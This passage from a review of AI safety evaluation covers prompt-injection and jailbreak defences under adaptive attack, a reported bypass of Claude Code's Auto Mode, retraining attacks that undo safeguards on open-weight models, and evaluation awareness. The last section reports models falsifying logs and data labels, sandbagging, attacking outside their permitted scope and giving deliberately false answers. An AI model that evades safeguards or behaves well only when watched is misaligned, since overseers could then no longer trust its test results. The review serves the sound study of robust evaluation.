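Static results were of some help in choosing between defences. On Gemini and on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, PIGuard had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in the static test and the lowest under adaptive attack. The static ranking of the other defences was less reliable. On Llama, MELON did better than Model Armor in the static test (23% against 33%) but worse under adaptive attack (95% against 82%).

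The study does not separate two causes of the gap between the static and adaptive columns. The search adapted its injections to the defence, but it also had up to 800 tries, while the static rate comes from one unchanging text. Some of the increase might have come from the extra tries alone. Researchers could measure that share by running a static attack as many times as the adaptive one. The conclusion that these defences are not robust would hold either way, provided that attackers in the threat model can keep trying.

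The adaptive results also suggest that some defences may help without being robust. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which fits the Gemini figures but not all of those for GPT-5 Mini. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate was 75% with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. With about 80 scenarios, the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain that difference, but each figure comes from a single run, so an unlucky search might explain part of it. They also expect that a larger budget would push the rates on GPT-5 Mini much higher.

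### Whether the attackers had too much help

One could object that Nasr and colleagues tested the defences against an unrealistically strong attacker. Their search received the filters' confidence scores, for example, which a company would probably not show to a stranger. If a filter's developers claimed only that it protects against people who can't see those scores, an attack that used the scores would not disprove their claim.

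The other results weaken this objection, because secrecy seems to have hindered attackers only a little. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked. The human competitors did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, but still beat every challenge.

Nasr and colleagues excluded agents that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted material, because the injections in most of their scenarios could not succeed against such a design. Their study is therefore strong evidence about defences that rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack, but it provides little evidence about defences that limit what an attack can change.

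### A smaller gap in a later study

Another comparison of static and adaptive attacks found a smaller difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo to test seven defences that Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. For each defence, it compared the highest success rate among the static attacks with the highest among six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the highest rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

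PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were again the strongest defences in the static test. Adaptive attacks succeeded against them at most 50% of the time, a much lower rate than Nasr and colleagues achieved against defences with the same names.

Even this smaller gap may be an overestimate, because He and colleagues measured the two rates on different cases. The static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, since running every adaptive attack on the full set would have cost too much. The static attacks might also have succeeded more often on those 40.

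Taking the highest of several measured success rates adds a further upward bias, which is larger in small tests. Suppose six attacks each have a true success rate of 35%, and their random errors are independent. The highest measured rate would average about 38% with 420 cases per attack and about 45% with 40.

A weaker search would also produce a smaller gap. He and colleagues based one of their six attacks on the settings that Nasr and colleagues had used, but the models were different, so we can't tell from the two studies which explanation is right. Even an adaptive attack's success rate is only a lower bound on how often a defence can be broken, so a defence with a 40% rate in one paper may be no better than one with a 90% rate in another if the attacks on it were weaker.

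The choice of attacks matters most when the people who built a defence also test it. He and colleagues report average success rates below 4% for adaptive attacks on their own defence. This result is promising, but attackers with no stake in the defence's success have yet to test it.

### Defences trained on the test

A defence can also look robust because its developers trained it on material from the test. Beyer and colleagues call this data leakage, and it is a familiar problem throughout machine learning. If a share $\lambda$ of the test requests closely resembles the training material, the measured rate is

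$$\lambda\, a_{\text{seen}} + (1-\lambda)\, a_{\text{new}},$$

where $a_{\text{seen}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the attack success rates on familiar and new requests. Suppose an invented defence lets through 2% of attacks on familiar requests and 40% on new ones. If 70% of the test is familiar, the measured rate is about 13%, a third of what a user with a new request would find.

Leakage can happen even when no requests are copied, because a defence can learn to block the output an attack targets. Many automatic attacks search for an input that makes the model begin its answer with a particular sentence agreeing to the request, and the test set supplies that sentence for each request. Training a model never to write these sentences makes the attacks fail, but the model may still give a harmful answer that begins differently. This resembles gradient masking, since the attack loses the signal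 that guides its search while the weakness remains.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against the GCG attack and presented with HarmBench. Its protection carried over fairly well to other attacks that try to make the model produce supplied sentences. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model revises the request, because PAIR relies much less on supplied sentences. Testing R2D2 only with GCG and similar attacks would have made it look much more robust than it was.

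Beyer and colleagues also looked for signs of this kind of training in other models. They gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and calculated the probability that each would begin its reply with the usual agreeable phrase. That probability was extremely low for many of the safety-trained models, including one with circuit breakers. Since the request was harmless, the training had apparently taught these models to avoid the wording itself. The experiment used only one request, but its result is consistent with the complete failure of circuit breakers under the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues.

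To prevent leakage, Beyer and colleagues recommend that maintainers split test sets into separate parts for training and testing and regularly release new requests, for instance every quarter. A good test also needs attacks that the developers did not train against, because new requests would not have revealed R2D2's weakness if researchers had kept using the same attack.

### Defences built for another kind of attack

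Some defences depend on a property that only certain attacks have. The GCG attack, for instance, produces text that looks like gibberish. Perplexity filters take advantage of this. They use a language model to measure how improbable a text is, and block anything above a threshold. According to figures that Pratap and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of GCG's strings have a perplexity above 1,000, far higher than that of ordinary prose.

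Pratap and colleagues tested such a filter and five other defences on jailbreaks in fluent language that they had collected from public sources. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials. Another defence deletes pieces from the end of a request to try to remove the adversarial part. The attack success rate was the same however much it deleted, because these jailbreaks had no separate adversarial part. A monitor that adds up suspicion scores over a whole conversation missed about 88% of the successful jailbreaks, although Pratap and colleagues had to choose the rule for adding them up themselves.

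These were static attacks by people who did not know which defence they faced, so the test was easier to pass than the one Carlini and colleagues recommend, which makes the failures more convincing. An easy test can show that a defence is useless for a particular purpose, even though it can't establish that a defence is robust.

However, the perplexity filter was not broken if a defence is judged only within its own threat model. Its inventors had said that it was for statistically unusual text. The fault would lie with those who installed it to stop jailbreaks in general because it had scored well against GCG.

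### Claude Code's Auto Mode

A dispute in August 2026 shows how a test of new attacks can still leave out the ones that matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user's permission for many of its actions. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look destructive or aimed at outside systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents several tests in support of the change.

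In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw a single dangerous command among the permission requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, and Auto Mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. A static test works fairly well for an agent's mistakes if its dangerous commands resemble real ones, because nobody is redesigning the mistakes to get past the classifier.

Anthropic also guarded against leakage. The safety company Apollo Research shared some successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

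That last figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, but this probably distorts it only slightly. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the other two numbers imply that it now misses about 8% of them. But the same company devised both sets of attacks, so the result may not hold for attackers with other ideas.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Two other Claude models did equally well.

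Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, but the attacks were not adaptive. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged. The attacks still succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, but only 0.09% of the time on average against the newest Claude models without Auto Mode.

The test could therefore show very little about what Auto Mode contributes. If the average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Assuming independent attempts, a classifier that did nothing would then have had roughly a one in seven chance of a perfect score. The 0% is weak evidence that the classifier helps, though it is good evidence that the newest models resist attacks developed for their predecessor.

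In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published on 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported an attack designed specifically for Claude Code's auto mode. A user asked Claude Code to summarise a website, and the attacker's program ended up running on the user's computer. The attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

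Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. For three successes in five, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 15% to 95%. But a single success would have shown that somebody could get past Auto Mode, and chance could not plausibly explain these results if the true rate were near zero.

The 0% and the 60% to 80% are compatible because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured how many of 72 prepared scenarios succeeded. Rehberger measured how reliably one attack worked after he had found it. His result doesn't show how many other attacks would work or how long they would take to find. The first test is more useful to someone worried about criminals who reuse old attacks on a large scale, while Rehberger's is more useful to a company whose valuable secrets might attract an expert.

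Rehberger and the injection test may not even have tried the same kind of attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, first described Rehberger's work as a prompt injection. Three days later he agreed with a commenter that it was not a classic one, because the model never followed hidden instructions from the website. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes it as a series of small decisions by the agent, each defensible. On that reading, Rehberger did not refute the 0% figure for prompt injection. He did show that Auto Mode could let through a kind of harm it is meant to prevent, which the injection test had not covered.

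Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to important systems. Rehberger advises people to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it. Isolation can limit the damage even when the classifier fails to recognise an attack.

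## Safeguards meant to survive changes to a model's weights

Isolating an agent protects people only while they control the computer it runs on. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it (train it further) on harmful material, which can undo the developer's safety training.

Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive changes to a model's weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still does well on a safety test after a broad range of strong attacks by someone with limited computing power. The limit is necessary because an attacker with enough computing power to train a whole model doesn't need this one. The model also has to remain useful, since overwriting its weights with random numbers would defeat every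 attack.

An evaluator therefore has to search over ways of retraining the model as well as over inputs. If $\theta$ stands for the released weights, the worst case is

$$\max_{t \in \mathcal{T},\; a \in \mathcal{A}} H\big(t(\theta), a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U\big(t(\theta)\big) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes to the weights that the attacker can afford, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible input attacks, $H$ measures how harmful the responses are, and $U$ measures the model's general ability. The condition on $U$ excludes attacks that ruin the model, and $\delta$ is the largest share of its ability that the attacker is willing to lose.

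An evaluator searching over four sets of training material, five learning rates (which control how far each training step moves the weights), four schedules for changing that rate and three batch sizes has 240 combinations to test. Repeating each one five times takes 1,200 training runs, even with only one wording of each request. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that every additional setting is another opportunity for the evaluator to make a mistake.

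Developers of leading models rarely test safeguards by adversarially retraining the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such a test run before release.

### Removed knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model that refuses a question about dangerous viruses may still have the answer stored in its weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge. Researchers often measure it with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without being dangerous themselves. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

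A score near 25% is ambiguous, because the model may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to show it in this test. To tell which, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes retraining the model on unrelated material, which should not bring the knowledge back if it is really gone.

They applied this check to RepNoise, a defence whose developers said it removed information about harmful content. After retraining on only 100 harmless examples, the model largely resumed answering harmful questions, so the defence had evidently hidden much of that information rather than removed it.

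### What TAR claimed

The best-known attempt at a tamper-resistant safeguard is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. They applied an unlearning method to Meta's Llama 3 8B, then repeatedly simulated short retraining attacks and adjusted the weights so that these attacks would fail. In the current version of their paper, they test TAR against up to 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps (weight updates) long. Qi and colleagues quote an earlier version, in which Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

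The results on WMDP's biosecurity questions looked impressive beside those for RMU, an established unlearning method.

| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. They also reported that it was less reliable against retraining at some learning rates and against a less compute-intensive form of retraining that updates relatively few parameters. A second version of TAR, designed to preserve refusals, helped much less. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

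### How the verdict on TAR changed

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks with the original code, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs of each attack, the published figures fell within the observed range, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best run, so an average over seeds would understate what an attacker can achieve.

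The attacks also worked more consistently with a widely used training library than with the original code, and a modest change to the training settings made them more reliable still. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first steps of retraining unstable, so that the attack damaged the model instead of teaching it. When Qi and colleagues kept those steps stable, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. The defence had obstructed one kind of attack without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

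One version of TAR failed without any retraining. It scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the benchmark's standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and read the whole answer. A later version fixed this, but retraining it on text it was supposed to remember also largely restored its biosecurity score. This is slightly weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the RepNoise result, because it depends on the text containing none of the knowledge TAR was meant to remove. TAR's developers had found many biology-related documents in the corresponding text for the earlier version.

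Averaging results across attacks had hidden part of the problem from the start. Of the 28 attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 were variations on retraining with the same data, and only two used the method that largely broke TAR. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and two restored it to 68%, the average would be 31%, which looks close to guessing, even though an attacker could reach 68% with either of those two.

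The corrected version also damaged the model more than the original tests had revealed. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. A model that can't discuss biology at all would also score near 25% on WMDP, so some of the apparent unlearning may have been general damage.

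Qi and colleagues used only retraining attacks, the kind that TAR's developers had said it would resist, so their results directly contradict that claim. They acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases.

### Testing 21 models in the same way

Developers of other defences had made similar claims, but nobody could compare them because each team chose its own attacks, training settings and measures of success. Four well-known defences shared no standard evaluation. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

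TamperBench, published in February 2026, applies nine kinds of tampering, ranging from ordinary retraining on harmless data to deliberate attempts to remove refusals, to 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a general ability test by no more than 10%. Without this condition, some attacks looked more dangerous than they were. One model complied with harmful requests, but its ability score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it was probably little help with them.

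The harm scores come from StrongREJECT, which uses a scale from 0 to 1. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, and only two of those defences, TAR and CRL, helped at all. CRL, which is related to circuit breakers, lowered the average score after harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference to the average after malicious retraining.

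TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, more than CRL did. But the model defended with TAR scored about 18% on ability before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so TAR's lower harm score may partly reflect worse answers rather than more refusals. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average harm from malicious attacks slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

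A defence's success also depends heavily on the strength of the attack. In one experiment, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against at most 64 steps of retraining on mostly harmless data. Against the full attack, the harm score was 0.82 or higher with every version of Booster and TAR in that experiment. Booster might therefore be useful against accidental damage, even though it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

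In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and another safeguard designed to resist retraining were also vulnerable, to varying degrees, to simpler known methods that require no retraining.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

TamperBench's experiments concern refusals, which leave the underlying knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training.

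The researchers attacked the filtered models by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, so filtering passed the check that RepNoise had failed.

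This was a long test by the standards of the field, but it covered few training settings. O'Brien and colleagues made four runs at one learning rate, whereas TamperBench uses 40 settings per attack. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a forum post titled *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing cost is small, and suggest that good training material would be the larger obstacle. WMDP's questions and data cost more than $200,000 to produce.

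The knowledge test was also limited. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The remaining questions still test facts, not the ability to carry out dangerous work. Filtering also did not stop a model from using information in a document supplied with the question. When the researchers combined such documents with retraining, all of their defences failed.

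In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the central result with *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They changed the weights in a way that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same, but alters how quickly it learns from further training. They then retrained the *Deep Ignorance* models for 293 steps, with three runs for each version.

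| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change removed the filtered model's disadvantage on questions used in the retraining. On new questions, which are better evidence of knowledge, it reduced the gap from about 15 points to 6. With only three runs, the remaining 6 points could be due to chance.

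Rosati and colleagues also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly, so that it took 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model in its original form. A developer who had removed no knowledge could therefore appear to have a more tamper-resistant model. But 293 steps are far fewer than 10,000, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion about the *Deep Ignorance* models to these runs. Their results give good reason to doubt that the speed of relearning measures how much knowledge is missing, though they don't establish that filtering has no effect.

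Other studies support filtering over unlearning, at least in small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical words and word pieces from the training data of models with 1.8 billion parameters. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo this filtering as to undo the unlearning method RMU, and filtering's advantage grew with model size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an alternative that concentrates unwanted knowledge in removable parameters. Undoing it took as many retraining steps as undoing strict filtering.

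In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. The model then needed to train on only 0.1 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, about 3,000 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures are not comparable, because the models, subjects and measures of success all differ. A model may also get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, without learning much medicine.

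Adding training steps that deliberately worsened the model's predictions of medical text raised the number of tokens required to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. By the end of a longer attack, however, this model had lost its advantage on medical questions over a model trained on text with individual words filtered out.

### What a developer can reasonably claim

Qi and colleagues compare a good safety claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that another tool or a longer attempt might open it.

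A claim about an open-weight model should describe the attacker, including the permitted changes to the weights and whether the attacker can supply documents with a question. It should give the number of retraining steps, the amount and type of text, the number of settings and repeated runs, and the worst result as well as the average. Developers can also report results throughout retraining, as *TamperTest* does, so that readers can see when a safeguard begins to fail.

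The claim must also specify which knowledge the safeguard restricts and what score counts as recovery. A safeguard that works for one subject may not work for another kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic and generally harmful text did not consistently make models more resistant to retraining. They suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts, which come from relatively few documents, than for general tendencies such as rudeness.

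*Deep Ignorance* could reasonably claim that filtering made it harder for models with 6.9 billion parameters to regain factual knowledge about biological threats during 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The evidence is four runs at one learning rate. The claim applies only to attackers who neither supply relevant documents with their questions nor first change how quickly the model learns. To make the same claim about a larger model, a developer would have to test that model before releasing it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

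## Models that answer differently when they are tested

A test before release predicts how a model will behave afterwards only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. If safety training makes a model behave better only when it recognises a test, the measured improvement will exceed the improvement in use, even if the test has valid requests, strong attacks and a perfect judge.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The term means only that a model treats a test differently from ordinary use or produces text that identifies it as a test, and doesn't imply consciousness. Awareness is voiced (or verbalised) when the model mentions the test in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Awareness can also be silent, in which case researchers have to infer it from the model's internal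 activity or from changes in its behaviour. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, a later answer doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while responding to the original prompt.

Models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested since at least 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a report from that year in which Claude 3 Opus, unprompted, reasoned that a search task might be a test. It also cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often work out the precise purpose of an alignment test. Such tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends, for instance when it has a chance to cheat.

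### A measured rate as a mixture

Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $h_R$ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and $h_U$ its rate in the others. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,h_R + (1-r)\,h_U.$$

A model may also mistake ordinary use for a test. If this happens in a share $r'$ of real cases, and the real cases are otherwise like the tests, the error is

$$\text{rate in use} - \text{measured rate} = (r-r')(h_U-h_R).$$

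A model that recognises every test but behaves no differently does not bias the results. If a model behaves worse when it recognises a test, the measured rate overstates the danger.

Suppose a model recognises 500 of 1,000 tests as tests, and misbehaves in 20% of those it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. After safety training, it never misbehaves in the 500 it recognises, but still misbehaves in 100 of the other 500. The measured rate falls from 20% to 10%, but if the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in real use is still 20%.

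Training could produce the same two figures just by making the model better at recognising tests. A model might misbehave in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If training raised the share of tests it recognises from none to half, its measured rate of misbehaviour would also fall from 20% to 10%.

Discarding every test in which the model writes that it is being tested corrects only part of the error. If the trained model does this in 200 of the 500 tests it recognises, 800 tests remain, with 100 cases of misbehaviour. The measured rate is then 12.5%, far below the true 20%, because the sample still includes 300 tests that the model recognised without mentioning it.

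### Training against covert misbehaviour

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied training meant to stop models from misbehaving covertly. They tested models in staged situations. In one, the model records values above a permitted limit, and the testers check whether it falsifies the log. In another, the model learns that its developers will remove some of its abilities if it scores highly, and the testers check whether it deliberately does badly. In a third, the testers give the model an impossible programming task and check whether it claims to have finished.

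*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the released version of OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". The 2025 study found that this awareness had a causal effect on how often o3 misbehaved. Measured covert actions could therefore fall after training partly because the model recognises the tests better.

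Schoen and Nitishinskaya then looked for where the remarks came from. Voiced awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of o3's ordinary training, which rewarded success at tasks and came before any safety training. That training included no alignment tests, so a developer can increase awareness without training a model on them. Misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased in many of the tests, so recognising a test did not reliably improve behaviour.

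They also counted metagaming, their term for a broader kind of reasoning in which a model considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The results of two of the tests moved in opposite directions between the end of that training stage and o3's release.

| Test | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

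The improvement in the log test has at least two possible explanations. o3 may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing about oversight while still responding to it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on a way to tell these explanations apart. The other test is a reason not to assume that more awareness always makes a model look safer, because a model can recognise a test and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards.

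### Awareness in developers' 2026 reports

Voiced awareness has become more common in recent models. In June 2026, Anthropic described it as significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's responses, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. In November, OpenAI reported still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that later versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but a rising rate is not enough to establish that.

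*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested. OpenAI suggests treating tests that produce metagaming much like tests whose questions leaked into the training data.

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of Astra's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period. If Astra behaved as badly as Sol whenever it did not recognise the test, the mixture formula implies that it recognised the test in more than 99% of runs. Astra voiced awareness far less often than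 that across Apollo's six tests, so its awareness would have to be almost entirely unvoiced or unusually high in this one. A real improvement seems more likely, but Apollo's figures can't establish it.

OpenAI obtained better evidence by making the test resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its programming agent, and had both models continue each one with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, so Astra had 53% fewer flags. Astra's output mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model's output mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

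As in the invented example, that check can't remove cases of silent recognition. But for silent recognition to explain the whole difference, Astra would have had to recognise, and behave perfectly in, more than half of the remaining tasks. This is less plausible because the simulation was fairly convincing. OpenAI showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. However, Astra may be better than the judge at spotting a simulation.

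In the original Codex traffic, which came from several models, the models voiced awareness of being tested in 0.76% of cases. Models therefore sometimes treat real work as a test, so $r'$ is slightly above zero.

That small number could matter a lot if a model behaves worse when it thinks it is in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

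If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, these results overstate the danger. The Institute has not yet determined how far this reasoning influenced Astra's actions. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted scope. A model that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation could therefore still cause harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

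### Experiments that change awareness

Researchers can't tell whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by comparing responses where it says it is being tested with responses where it doesn't. The tests a model recognises most easily may also be the ones with the most obvious correct choice. A better experiment would vary the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

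*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. In a task about donations and bets, the sentence made models say more often that they were being tested, and it greatly reduced the measured bias. The study concludes that the original bias is unlikely to have been caused by models recognising the test without saying so, since a model that already recognised the test should not have reacted to the sentence.

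That argument rules out complete recognition better than partial recognition. A model that had recognised 30% of the prompts as tests could still react to the sentence in the other 70%. An explicit announcement is also not quite the same as recognition. The model may treat the sentence as an instruction to be careful, and it might react differently if it had inferred from the scenario that someone was testing it.

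Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that voiced awareness had limited influence on behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. It also cites Li and colleagues, who separate a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to act on that recognition. In the formula, the ability is $r$ and the tendency is the difference between $h_U$ and $h_R$. Developers mostly publish estimates of the voiced part of $r$, and the size of the bias can't be worked out from these.

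The effect evidently varies between models and between tests, so finding no effect in one model is little reassurance about another. A developer could run an experiment like the one in *Value Leakage* on its own safety tests before and after training. If the announcement makes little difference before training and a large difference afterwards, the training has probably taught the model to behave well mainly when it is observed.

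### Harmful-sounding answers that are false

Models can also appear more dangerous in tests than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* summarises work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who found that some models respond to harmful requests with deliberately deceptive answers that sound harmful but do not work. Judges then count these answers as successful attacks.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives usable answers to 10 and gives deliberately false answers to 30. A judge that can't detect the false answers counts them as successful attacks and reports an attack success rate of 40%. If new training turns all 30 false answers into refusals, the reported rate falls to 10%, even though attackers still get the same 10 usable answers. A team could credit the training with a large reduction in risk when it had changed only how the model withholds information.

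Researchers disagree about whether a false answer should count as a failure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers could count even wrong information as harmful because they judged whether the model intended to comply. This rule is reasonable because few labellers can check a chemical procedure, and nobody should test one by following it. A model that tries to help but makes a mistake may also get it right after an upgrade.

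Those reasons apply to honest mistakes. A deliberately false answer is not an attempt to help the attacker, so even a rule based on intent should arguably treat it as a kind of refusal. But a labeller sees only the text, and a deliberate falsehood can look identical to an honest mistake.

If the threat model assumes an attacker who wants working instructions, usefulness is the better criterion, and StrongREJECT's scoring moves towards it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* itself cites research which found that many supposed jailbreaks were invented or practically useless, and that counting them misrepresents the risk. But a false answer may contain some correct steps, and deceiving users is itself a fault, especially when the model has misjudged someone with a legitimate question. Developers could report usable answers, false answers and refusals separately instead of combining both concerns in one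 number.

### Measuring activity inside the model

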